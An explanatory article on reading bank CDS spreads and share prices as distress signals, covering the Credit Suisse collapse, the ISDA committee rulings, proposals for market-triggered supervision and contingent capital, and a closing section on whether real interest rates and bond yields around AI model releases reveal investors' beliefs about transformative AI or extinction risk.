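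The bank may have been less sound than its ratios indicated, though. A Swiss parliamentary committee investigated the collapse for more than a year, placed the main responsibility on the bank's management, and found no misconduct by the authorities that had caused the crisis. But it criticised FINMA for relaxing the capital requirements in 2017, which obscured the bank's true state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Bank Watchdog Blundered on Credit Suisse, Report Finds* (2024). The relief mattered most for the group's parent company, which FINMA itself called the weakest link in the chain.

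Investors also did not know how much capital the Swiss regulator, FINMA, thought Credit Suisse needed. After the bank did poorly in stress tests, FINMA had set it a target Tier 1 ratio of 20%, which the bank did not disclose. The Tier 1 ratio counts AT1 bonds as well as shareholders' equity.

Prices could have reflected Credit Suisse's expected future losses rather than hidden insolvency or a baseless panic. The bank lost 7.3 billion francs in 2022, and it was unclear whether it would ever be reliably profitable again. A bank can own good assets and still be worth much less than its book equity, because shareholders subtract the losses they expect over the coming years. Poor prospects also give depositors a reason to leave. The investors who valued Credit Suisse at a quarter of its tangible book equity in October 2022 may have been right about its future without thinking that its loans were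 bad.

UBS's accounts offer the best evidence on the value of Credit Suisse's assets. UBS recorded a gain of about $29 billion on the purchase because it valued what it acquired at that much more than the price it paid. Writing off the AT1 bonds had removed about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's debt, but adding that debt back still leaves assets worth roughly $15 billion more than debts. This makes a large hidden insolvency unlikely, although UBS made the valuation after the panic, when a stronger owner and the state had reassured customers, so it doesn't show what the assets would have fetched on 17 March.

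On this evidence, the CDS spread mainly tracked the risk of a run on a weak but probably solvent bank. That risk was real, and the spread was a better guide to it than the capital ratio was, but it would have been a very misleading guide to the bank's hidden losses.

### Why the swaps did not pay

On 15 March some of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds traded at 23% of their face value. Assuming such a bond would be worth 70% of face value if the bank survived on its own and nothing otherwise, and ignoring interest, that price implied a two-thirds chance of a total loss. One-year CDS at 1,200 basis points implied an 18% chance of default. The two prices were compatible because a rescue could wipe out AT1 bonds and protect the creditors whose debt the CDS covered, as happened that weekend.

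As part of the takeover, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of 16.5 billion francs. Ordinary bondholders and depositors lost nothing. CDS spreads on the bank fell sharply once investors knew that UBS would take over its debts.

A buyer of protection could lose almost all of the upfront payment in those few days, despite being right that Credit Suisse could not survive alone. Suppose someone paid 26 points upfront for one-year protection on $10 million of debt, or $2.6 million, and the spread then fell to 200 basis points. The contract would be worth about one point, or $100,000.

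European CDS contracts on banks have three main credit events: bankruptcy, failure to pay and governmental intervention. ISDA added the third to its standard definitions in 2014, after the Dutch state's rescue of the bank SNS had shown that a government could cancel a bank's debts without either of the other two occurring. If the AT1 write-off counted as governmental intervention, CDS on Credit Suisse's subordinated debt would pay out. Hedge funds including FourSixThree Capital and Diameter Capital Partners bought such contracts after the takeover, according to swissinfo.ch's *CDS panel*, while Citigroup, Barclays and JPMorgan told clients that a payout was unlikely.

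The question reached ISDA's committee for Europe on 11 May, a few days before the 60-day limit for raising it. On 17 May all eleven members voted no, as the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2023) records. Their reasoning had three steps:

1. A subordinated CDS covers debts that rank level with, or ahead of, a reference bond. For Credit Suisse this was a sterling bond that it had issued in 2000 and repaid in 2020.
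2. Under their terms, the AT1 bonds ranked below that bond.
3. The contracts therefore did not cover the AT1 bonds, and writing them off could not be a credit event.

The outcome for CDS holders depended on the ranking of a bond that no longer existed, so the committee never had to decide whether a government had intervened within the meaning of the CDS definitions. By the end of March 2023, the Swiss state had lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs and cancelled 16.5 billion francs of its debt. The legal commentary *The ISDA Determination Committee has reached a decision* (cdbf.ch) points out that the committee also left open whether AT1 bonds count as borrowed money.

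The day after the first ruling, another market participant asked whether Credit Suisse had gone bankrupt, which under ISDA's definition includes being unable to pay debts. This question also covered CDS on senior debt. The supporting documents included a speech by the chairman and the emergency laws. On 22 May the committee again voted eleven to none against a payout. It gave no specific reasons, but Credit Suisse had kept paying its debts and had not entered insolvency proceedings anywhere.

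Committee members trade CDS themselves, and three of them were the banks that had predicted the result to their clients. Credit Suisse was also a member at the time but took no part. A biased ruling is less likely because the vote was unanimous and the eleven voters included eight banks, the hedge funds Elliott and Citadel, and the bond investor Pimco.

### The dispute over the write-off

Holders of the AT1 bonds challenged the write-off in court, and their case depends on a similar question about which event is specified in a contract. The bonds' terms allowed a complete write-off in a "viability event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support. FINMA (2023) argued that the state-backed loans of 19 March met this condition.

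About 3,000 investors appealed FINMA's order to write off Credit Suisse bonds. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked the order in a test case. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that the court found Credit Suisse had been sufficiently capitalised in March 2023, so the event that would permit a write-off had not occurred. The court also held that the emergency provision authorising the order was unconstitutional. The capital finding concerns regulatory requirements and does not establish what the bank's assets were worth.

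FINMA said it would appeal, and the lower court suspended the other cases until the Federal Supreme Court rules. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported that the AT1 case was still pending on 22 October 2026. The Supreme Court had just sided with the government in a related dispute over cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse managers, and said the lower court had read the law too narrowly. Bilanz thought this ruling helped the government in the AT1 case. Bondholders had also lost in New York in July 2026, when an appeals court rejected their suit against Switzerland (Frank (2026), in *CS-Übernahme*).

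A win for the bondholders would probably not revive the CDS claims. The committee can reopen a question only if new information emerges, and a second commentary, cdbf.ch's *Continuation and end of Credit Default Swaps on Credit Suisse*, judged that the relevant facts about the bonds' ranking were already known.

### Deutsche Bank on 24 March 2023

On 24 March, five days after the takeover, Deutsche Bank looked like the next bank to fail. Its five-year CDS spread rose above 200 basis points, from about 140 two days earlier. Its shares fell by as much as 14% during the day and closed 8.5% lower, cutting its market value by about €1.6 billion.

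Deutsche Bank had little in common with Credit Suisse by then. It had made a profit of more than €5 billion in 2022 and faced no run by depositors. On 14 March, one-year default protection on Credit Suisse had cost 836 basis points, about nine times as much as on Deutsche Bank. Deutsche Bank's spread subsided, and the bank needed no rescue.

Regulators suspected that very little trading had caused the jump. Press reports at the time said they were looking at a single trade of about €5 million in CDS on the bank's junior debt. Andrea Enria, then head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank, said the following week that the market for CDS on individual companies was opaque, shallow and illiquid. He thought a few million euros of trading could spread fear to banks with a trillion euros in assets and affect their share prices and deposits.

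Nobody has shown that the trade caused the fall. Investors were nervous about every European bank that week, and the write-down of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds had made them reassess other banks' junior debt. Still, a spread that one small trade might have moved is weak evidence about a bank with more than €1 trillion of assets.

Deutsche Bank's signal was also modest. Assuming 40% recovery, the rise in its spread from 140 to 220 basis points raised the implied chance of default within a year from 2.3% to 3.6%. An alarm set at 300 basis points would have flagged Credit Suisse in October 2022 but not Deutsche Bank, while one set at 200 would have flagged both.

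Traders dismissed Credit Suisse's spread in October 2022 because trading volume was low, and regulators gave the same reason for dismissing Deutsche Bank's in March 2023. The traders were wrong, so low volume would not have distinguished the two cases in advance. Daily deposit figures would have done so much better, but only the banks and their supervisors had those figures.

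## What happens when creditors and regulators act on the signals

Lenders, trading partners and supervisors watch a bank's CDS spread and share price, and their responses can change what happens to the bank. If the spread widens, lenders may withdraw their funding and help cause a default, or a government may step in and prevent one.

### How a wider spread can weaken a bank

Suppose bad news widens the spread of a bank with assets of 100, debts of 95 and yearly profits of 1. The damage can then build up in four steps:

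1. Lenders charge the bank more. If it has to renew 30 of its debts within the year and pays 200 basis points more on them, its yearly profit falls by 0.6.
2. Trading partners demand more collateral, which uses up cash. JPMorgan did this to Lehman in its last week.
3. Trading partners who would lose money in a default buy CDS to protect themselves, as banks did with Credit Suisse. In a thin market, their buying widens the spread.
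4. Other lenders see the wider spread, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the news alone adds 100 basis points to the bank's spread, and each increase causes a further increase f times as large. If f is below 1, the cycle fades, and the total increase is 100 × (1 + f + f² + ...), or 100 / (1 − f). That is 143 basis points when f is 0.3 and 500 when f is 0.8. If f is 1 or more, the spread keeps rising until the bank loses its funding or someone rescues it.

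f is probably small at a bank that could survive any run, because its lenders have little reason to fear each other's withdrawals. It can be much larger at a bank that survives only if its creditors stay, so the same CDS trade could be harmless at the first bank and dangerous at the second.

Falling share prices can do similar damage by making new capital more expensive. A bank whose shares are worth $5 billion in total can raise $1 billion by giving new investors about 17% of the company. If the share price halves first, it has to give them about 29%.

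### Did traders bring banks down?

The timing of some crises fits this account. Credit Suisse's CDS spreads, for example, jumped around the time customers made large withdrawals in October 2022 and March 2023. But traders and depositors were reacting to the same news, so the timing doesn't show that one group caused the other to act.

Better evidence would come from a change in trading unrelated to the banks' condition. The closest example is the SEC's ban on short selling in about 800 financial shares from 19 September to 8 October 2008. Bank shares fell further during the ban, so the fall clearly didn't depend on short selling. Because the whole market was collapsing at the time, short selling might still have made matters worse earlier.

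Silicon Valley Bank's depositors ran even though the bank had no actively traded CDS and only modest short interest, which is evidence that a run does not need CDS traders or short sellers. Before the 2008 crisis, short sellers concentrated on banks whose accounts already contained warning signs, so they seem to have been detecting weak banks more than attacking sound ones.

Buying CDS is a risky way to profit from destroying a bank, because a rescue can make the contracts almost worthless, as it did at Credit Suisse. Combining a small CDS purchase with a short sale of the shares would make more sense. Deutsche Bank's shares fell on 24 March 2023 after a reportedly small CDS trade. Someone who had shorted 1% of the bank's shares would have gained about €16 million that day, though nobody has shown that anyone did this.

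The evidence is consistent with traders hastening a run on a weak bank by days or weeks, but it gives little support to the idea that they can make a sound bank fail.

### A rule that would act on CDS spreads

Some economists want regulators to respond to prices automatically. Hart and Zingales (2011), in *A New Capital Regulation for Large Financial Institutions*, proposed a rule modelled on a margin call, in which a broker tells an investor to add money or lose the investment. It would work as follows:

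1. Each large financial firm must have some long-term debt that ranks behind its deposits, short-term loans and derivatives. CDS on this junior debt provide the signal.
2. If the average spread over a month exceeds a threshold, such as 100 basis points, the firm can sell new shares to bring it down.
3. If the spread stays high, the regulator examines the firm. If the debt looks safe, the regulator says so and lends the firm public money to prove it.
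4. If the debt is at risk, the regulator takes over. Shareholders lose everything, a receiver replaces the chief executive, and junior creditors lose at least 20% of what the firm owes them.

The threat of a takeover is meant to make shareholders accept new capital early. Suppose a bank owes 96 and its assets will end up worth either 110 or 90, with equal chances. Selling shares for 6 raises those figures to 116 and 96, which makes the debt safe. The shares will then be worth 20 or nothing in total, an average of 10, so the new investors need 60% of the company in return for their 6. The old shareholders keep a stake worth 4, which is less than the 7 they had before but better than losing everything. If the bank owed more than 100, it could not raise enough even by giving new investors the whole company, so the rule has to take effect before losses grow that large.

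Hart and Zingales looked back at one-year CDS spreads from 2007 and 2008 to choose a threshold. They counted seven firms as failures, including some that the government or a buyer had rescued. The table gives monthly averages in basis points.

| Firm | Nine months before failure | Six months before |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | 10 | 121 |
| Lehman Brothers | 106 | 288 |
| Washington Mutual | 430 | 957 |
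| Wachovia | 45 | 176 |
| Merrill Lynch | 177 | 282 |
| AIG | 70 | 234 |
| Citigroup | 44 | 162 |

A threshold of 100 would have flagged all seven firms six months ahead, and three of them nine months ahead. Among five firms that Hart and Zingales counted as survivors, Morgan Stanley would have crossed it on 13 November 2007 and Goldman Sachs on 14 February 2008. Wells Fargo, Bank of America and JPMorgan would have crossed it only between 18 and 29 September 2008, after Lehman's bankruptcy. A threshold of 40 would have flagged Wells Fargo as early as November 2007, and they thought it produced too many false alarms.

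These results are impressive, but they come from twelve firms in one crisis, and Hart and Zingales chose the threshold after seeing what happened. Nine of the twelve would have crossed it by the end of March 2008, so most of the largest US financial firms would have needed new capital within a few months of each other. Raising it then might have been better than waiting until the autumn. But Hart and Zingales acknowledge that firms might cut lending instead of raising capital, and suggest that regulators could adjust the threshold to economic conditions.

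The rule would also change the spreads it relies on. If junior creditors always lost exactly 20% in a takeover, a spread of 100 basis points would imply a hazard rate of 5% a year, compared with 1.7% under the conventional assumption of a 60% loss.

The regulator's examination is meant to stop traders from forcing the takeover of a sound bank, but Hart and Zingales's proof assumes that the regulator learns as much as the chief executive knows. Officials and economists still disagree about whether Lehman was solvent, years after investigators went through its records. FINMA judged Credit Suisse solvent even in March 2023, so under Hart and Zingales's proposal the regulator would have had to lend the bank public money to back its judgment.

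### When an expected rescue hides the need for one

Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, showed that a price can stop being informative once traders expect a supervisor to act on it. Suppose traders know what a bank's shares would be worth without help, but the supervisor doesn't. The supervisor wants to help only if that value is below 5, and help would add 2. If traders expect this policy, prices will be as follows:

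| Value without help | Does the bank need help? | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | 6 |
| 6 | No | 6 |
| 8 | No | 8 |

A price of 6 could belong to a weak bank that traders expect the supervisor to help, or to a sound bank that needs no help. The supervisor can't solve this by treating both banks alike, because 6 would then be the wrong price for one of them. If every bank priced at 6 received help, the sound bank would be worth 8, and if none did, the weak bank would be worth 4.

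If the supervisor has no other information, no set of prices is consistent with what both sides know. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading, because dealers would lose money at any price they quoted.

The supervisor can avoid the problem with a good enough estimate from bank examinations. If that estimate is never wrong by more than 0.9, the weak bank will appear to be worth at most 4.9 and the sound one at least 5.1. If it can be wrong by 1.5, an estimate of 5 could describe either bank. In general, the largest possible error must be less than half the benefit of the help. Prices therefore can't replace examinations, even in a model where traders know everything about the bank.

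A supervisor with moderately good information may still misread the market. Relying on share prices can lead it to intervene too much, and relying on debt prices can lead it to intervene too little. Bond and colleagues show that the supervisor can solve this problem by watching both or by publishing its own estimate before trading starts, but neither helps if the estimate is poor. Another solution is a contract that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. In the example, a contract on the weak bank would be expensive and one on the sound bank would be nearly worthless, although the two banks' shares cost the same.

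Real prices sometimes move as the theory predicts. Bond and colleagues cite work by DeYoung and others (2001), who found that the debt of weaker US banks rose in price when examiners gave the banks unexpectedly poor grades. Investors apparently expected the examiners to make the banks fix their problems.

Prices can distinguish a weak bank from a sound one if intervention hurts the owners of the traded security. If intervention reduced the value of the weak bank's shares by 2, they would trade at 2 and the sound bank's would remain at 6. Hart and Zingales set a minimum loss of 20% for junior creditors for this reason. It keeps the CDS spread high at a weak bank even if traders expect the receiver to run it well.

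The expectation that a supervisor will help a troubled bank can also discourage investors from trading on what they know. An investor who sells the bank's shares short at 10, knowing that they are worth 6, expects to make 4 per share. If the selling alerts a supervisor who restores their value to 10, the profit disappears. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) found that informed investors in their model avoid large trades on bad news for this reason. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, concluded that a government may sometimes do best to commit to relying less on prices, so that prices stay informative.

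### Debt that turns into shares

Contingent capital is debt that turns into shares, or loses its value, when a bank gets into trouble. The economist Mark Flannery originally proposed in 2005 that a low share price would trigger the conversion. The bank would then owe less without having to find new investors during a crisis.

Banks have issued a lot of this debt, including Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, but generally with a trigger based on capital ratios instead of market prices. *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2015) reports that banks had sold more than 300 issues worth over $360 billion by 2015, none with a market trigger. The typical trigger was a capital ratio of 7%. Credit Suisse's ratio was about twice that shortly before it failed, so such a trigger would not have come close to converting its debt in time.

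The same draft cites evidence from Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, about large banks before Lehman's failure. Regulatory capital ratios hardly distinguished the banks that would need help from the others, but the market value of their shares had fallen much further.

A share-price trigger has its own difficulty, because conversion changes the share price. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) illustrated this with a bank that has one share, ordinary debt of 90 and convertible debt of 10. All the debt is due now, and the convertible debt turns into new shares if the share price is 5 or less. Without conversion, the share is worth the assets minus 100. With conversion, each share is worth the assets minus 90, divided by the total number of shares.

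| New shares | Assets | Price without conversion | Price with conversion | Prices consistent with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 106 | 6 | 4 | Both |
| 1 | 104 | 4 | 7 | Neither |
| 2 | 106 | 6 | 5.33 | Only 6 |
| 2 | 104 | 4 | 4.67 | Only 4.67 |

In the first row, traders' expectations are self-fulfilling. If they expect no conversion, they will pay 6, which is above the trigger, so no conversion happens. If they expect conversion, they will pay 4, which causes it. In the second row, a price of 4 would require conversion, but conversion would raise the price to 7, which is too high to trigger it.

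Two new shares avoid both problems because, at the trigger price of 5, they are worth the 10 that the bank owed. Conversion then transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. But the right number of shares changes over time. In another of Sundaresan and Wang's examples, the convertible debt is worth only 5.83 some time before it falls due, so the right number is about 1.17. A contract can't easily specify these changes in advance. A neutral conversion also gives up the chance to penalise shareholders for taking large risks.

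When two prices are possible, investors have a reason to push for the one they prefer. In the first row, bondholders receive 10 if their bonds don't convert and three shares worth 12 if they do, so they gain by selling the shares short until the trigger is hit. Sundaresan and Wang point to a similar fight over Venezuelan government bonds in 1994 and 1995. A fund owned options that would pay out if the bonds reached a certain price. It bought bonds to push the price up while the bank that had sold the options tried to hold it down. About a fifth of the bonds changed hands.

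Laboratory experiments found related problems. Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, summarises a study in which people traded an asset whose value changed if its price crossed a conversion trigger. Prices often moved away from the asset's underlying value, and often crossed the trigger when they should not have. For some underlying values, such errors happened more than half the time. When conversion hurt shareholders, the errors were concentrated at values just above the trigger, where they may do less harm.

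Later work has weakened the theoretical objection. Glasserman and Nouri (2016) showed in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure* that continuous trading largely removes the problem of several possible prices if conversion hurts shareholders. In the example with three new shares, a share is worth 5 after conversion when assets are 110. As assets fall towards 110, buyers allow for the coming conversion, so the price falls smoothly to 5 without having to jump between two possible values.

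Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) then found an error in the main theorem of the published version of Sundaresan and Wang's *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015). They confirmed that a single price can exist when conversion benefits bondholders at shareholders' expense. In an earlier draft, they also found that debt with no repayment date, such as AT1 bonds, usually has a single price even when conversion hurts bondholders.

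These replies assume that trading never stops and that everyone knows what the bank's assets are worth, which are both doubtful in a crisis. Berg and Schliephake (2024), in *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information*, dropped both assumptions. In their model, each trader has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the bank's assets, so traders can't be sure what others expect. If the estimates are accurate enough, only one outcome is possible. But conversion happens at higher asset values than the trigger alone would imply, and it becomes more likely the more it dilutes existing shareholders. Heavy dilution could therefore cause conversions at banks that don't need them.

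### How supervisors use prices now

Supervisors mostly treat prices as a reason to ask questions. Bond and colleagues cite research from 2003 and 2005 showing that US supervisors made substantial use of market information when assessing banks. European Banking Authority guidelines include CDS spreads and share prices among the indicators that banks should monitor in their recovery plans. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the bank discusses what to do but is not forced to raise capital.

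The automatic rules use accounting figures instead. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to restrict or close banks whose capital ratios fall below set levels. Prescott notes that Washington Mutual still counted as well capitalised under these rules on 25 September 2008, the day regulators seized it. Its one-year CDS spread had averaged 430 basis points nine months earlier. At other US banks that failed in the crisis, the FDIC's losses averaged about 24% of assets, which suggests that the accounting triggers often took effect too late.

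Switzerland's main reform after Credit Suisse also relies on capital, this time to back the UBS parent bank's investments in its foreign subsidiaries. If the parent funds those investments partly with debt, a loss at a subsidiary can quickly weaken the parent, as happened at Credit Suisse. The government wanted shareholders' equity to cover 100% of the investments. UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said that using AT1 bonds for part of the requirement would be "bearable", according to Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026).

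On 23 September 2026, the upper house of the Swiss parliament chose a 90% equity requirement by 29 votes to 16 (trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026)). UBS estimated that this would add about $16 billion to the parent bank's capital requirement (EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026)). The lower house's economic committee backed the same figure in November, ahead of a decision by the full chamber (*Lex UBS* (2026)).

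If a foreign subsidiary worth 10 lost half its value, the 9 of equity behind it could absorb the whole loss, even if nobody had spotted the trouble early. But extra capital would not necessarily stop a run by depositors who had lost confidence for other reasons, and such a run was a large part of what happened at Credit Suisse.

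## Bond, share and swap prices as indicators of AI risk

Economists have looked for beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) in the prices of ordinary securities, much as supervisors use a bank's CDS spread to judge its condition. One worry is that an advanced AI system could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and could in the worst case kill everyone. No bond, share or CDS pays out on that event, so prices can reflect beliefs about it only indirectly, through what people do with their money when they think it might happen.

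### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

The best-known argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set it out in an essay first posted in January 2023. People who expect humanity to die out soon have little reason to save, because nobody will be around to spend the savings. People who expect to be far richer soon also have little reason to, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be then. Both groups want to lend less and borrow more, so real interest rates should rise.

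To see how much, suppose someone lends a dollar for T years at a real rate r. The loan grows to exp(r × T) dollars, but three things make each of those dollars worth less than a dollar today:

- Impatience at a yearly rate δ multiplies its value by exp(−δ × T).
- A yearly extinction risk m leaves a probability of only exp(−m × T) that anyone is alive to spend it.
- If spending grows by g a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of exp(−σ × g × T). The number σ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

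Lending is worth exactly as much as spending when these factors cancel out, which gives:

- real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + curvature × growth

With impatience of 1%, a curvature of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues use these values and show that growth of 30% a year, a level some researchers associate with advanced AI, would raise the rate to 31%. Real rates in their historical data never went above 5%.

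A 20% chance of extinction within ten years leaves an 80% chance of survival. The yearly risk is then −ln(0.8) / 10, or 2.2%, so the ten-year real rate rises from 3% to 5.2%. If the risk ended after ten years, it would add only 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year rate.

When investors think several futures are possible, the rate depends on the average value of an extra dollar across them. In the table, impatience is 1%, curvature is 1, and growth is 2% in every case not listed.

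| What investors expect over ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% |
| 20% chance of extinction | 5.2% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth | 4.0% |
| 10% chance that spending falls to half today's level | 1.7% |
| 10% chance of extinction and 10% chance that spending halves | 2.6% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds about one percentage point to real interest rates, almost exactly as much as a 10% chance of extinction would. Extra money would have almost no value if everyone were rich and none if everyone were dead, so a high real rate can't show whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction.

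The prospect of a disaster with survivors lowers the rate, because people save to prepare for it. In the last row, investors see a 20% chance of one kind of catastrophe or the other, yet the rate is lower than if they expected none. Chow and colleagues accept that disasters short of extinction can lower real rates. Their argument therefore holds only if investors worry mainly about extinction, rather than about wars, collapses or mass unemployment caused by AI.

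### Low rates and the evidence behind the formula

In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world within 30 to 50 years or bond markets were badly wrong. The puzzle remained as AI improved. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

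The essay compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the US, UK, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before higher growth. Taken literally, the pattern predicted growth of 2.6% a year from a US ten-year rate of 1.6%. The data cover only a few decades, the periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the data contain much less evidence than the number of points suggests.

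The essay became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which was revised again in June 2026. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the paper compares countries and finds that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect more growth and where more growth follows. Earlier studies, often using short-term rates or weaker measures of inflation, had found a modest or negative relationship.

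Nobody has comparable data on extinction risk. The best available evidence is about individuals who learn that they may die sooner or later than they thought. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors would react the same way to a disputed argument about AI.

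Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the growth half of the argument because economic growth can take different forms. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon be worth little to them. But if it created kinds of goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that slow ageing, people might want to save for them. Andrews and Farboodi note that models in which the variety of goods keeps growing can combine fast growth with flat or falling real rates.

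### The objection that nobody collects on extinction

A trader who bought protection on Lehman Brothers before its bankruptcy received more than 91 cents for every dollar insured. The prospect of such a payout gives informed traders a reason to correct a wrong price. Critics of the interest-rate argument point out that someone who correctly predicts extinction could not collect any winnings or spend them afterward. It would make more sense for that person to spend more now. One person's spending hardly affects the world's supply of savings, so rates would stay low until a very large number of people, or very rich ones, did the same.

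Chow and colleagues reply that people who think markets are wrong can profit before anything happens. They can borrow cheaply over a long period and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research, or they can bet that real rates will rise as other investors become worried. Chow and colleagues estimated that, if the market was wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

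The second trade could be very profitable. If the real rate on a 30-year inflation-linked bond that pays only at maturity rises from 1.6% to 3.8%, its price falls by 48%. Someone who had sold such bonds short could then buy them back for about half of what they sold them for.

But this bet pays only if many other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money. Buyers of bank CDS can also profit from a change of opinion before any default, but they still get a payout if prices don't move until the bank fails. The bond trader gets nothing if prices don't move before extinction. A fund manager who expects extinction in ten years, but expects other investors to notice only in the last few months, would have to hold a losing position for most of the decade. Borrowing to spend avoids this problem, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow without a plan to repay.

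The reply is more convincing for explosive growth, since someone who correctly predicts a boom will be alive to collect the profit, even if the money matters less to them by then. For extinction, a low real rate shows that most wealth belongs to people who are not acting as if they expect it. The low rate is weaker evidence that well-informed traders have examined the risk and judged it small.

### How bond yields moved around 30 model releases

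The level of real rates depends on government borrowing, ageing populations and much else, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes instead. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they studied yields on US government bonds around the release of major AI models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A bond's yield is the interest rate implied by its price. Their sample has 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

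Yields fell around these release dates, by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is plausible because outside experts had early access to at least some of the models.

The researchers classified the news in each release using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events without betting money. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around 13, which they call "slower". The large falls in yields came around the faster releases.

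Many other events moved bonds in those three years, and with so many releases the periods around them overlap. The researchers used a regression to separate the overlapping effects and then checked in three ways whether chance could explain the result:

1. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as in the real list, and counted how often the random dates produced equally large movements. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random.
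2. They kept the real dates and moved the series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, but it meant dropping every release after 7 July 2025.
3. They ranked the releases by the change in the Metaculus forecast and by the change in yields, and compared the two rankings.

The table gives the results of the first two tests as p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of seeing a movement at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

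| Test | Trading days each side of release | All 30 releases | 17 faster | 13 slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 15 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Random dates | 30 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| Shifted yields | 15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Shifted yields | 30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the faster releases in the shorter period and much weaker elsewhere. The comparison of rankings shows the same pattern. For 20-year government bonds, the correlation was 0.59 over the shorter period, meaning that yields tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward more. The relationship was significant over that period but not over the longer one.

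The failure of Silicon Valley Bank could have distorted the result. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after regulators closed the bank, when frightened investors were buying government bonds. The estimates hardly changed when Andrews and Farboodi left out that date or any other single date. Leaving out some combinations of two or three dates did make the result for faster releases statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The result also held for long maturities when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, economic data releases or bond auctions.

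An earlier version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. Sixteen of the 30 dates in the new version come from 2025, when yields also fell around faster releases. The original finding is therefore less likely to have been a fluke.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The formula instead predicts that yields should rise if faster progress makes either extinction or explosive growth more likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how investors' beliefs must have changed if a simple version of the theory were correct. With a curvature of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth in spending by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by the curvature.

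The second figure adds up to 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases. To fall that far, the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance would have had to be at least 2.9% in late 2022. That is hard to believe when the entire 30-year real rate was 1.6%.

They also tested part of this explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones that mature on the same day. Both are worthless if everyone is dead by then, so a change in the chance of extinction changes both prices by the same percentage. But around the model releases, long-dated ordinary bonds became more expensive compared with inflation-linked ones. Changing fears of extinction therefore can't be the whole explanation, and investors may also have lowered their inflation forecasts.

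Other economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even though investors expect more growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI makes shareholders rich, while people who live on wages and keep their savings in safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Their demand for safe bonds pushes the safe interest rate to nearly zero, even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result through a different mechanism, in which AI enriches wealthy households that save much of what they gain.

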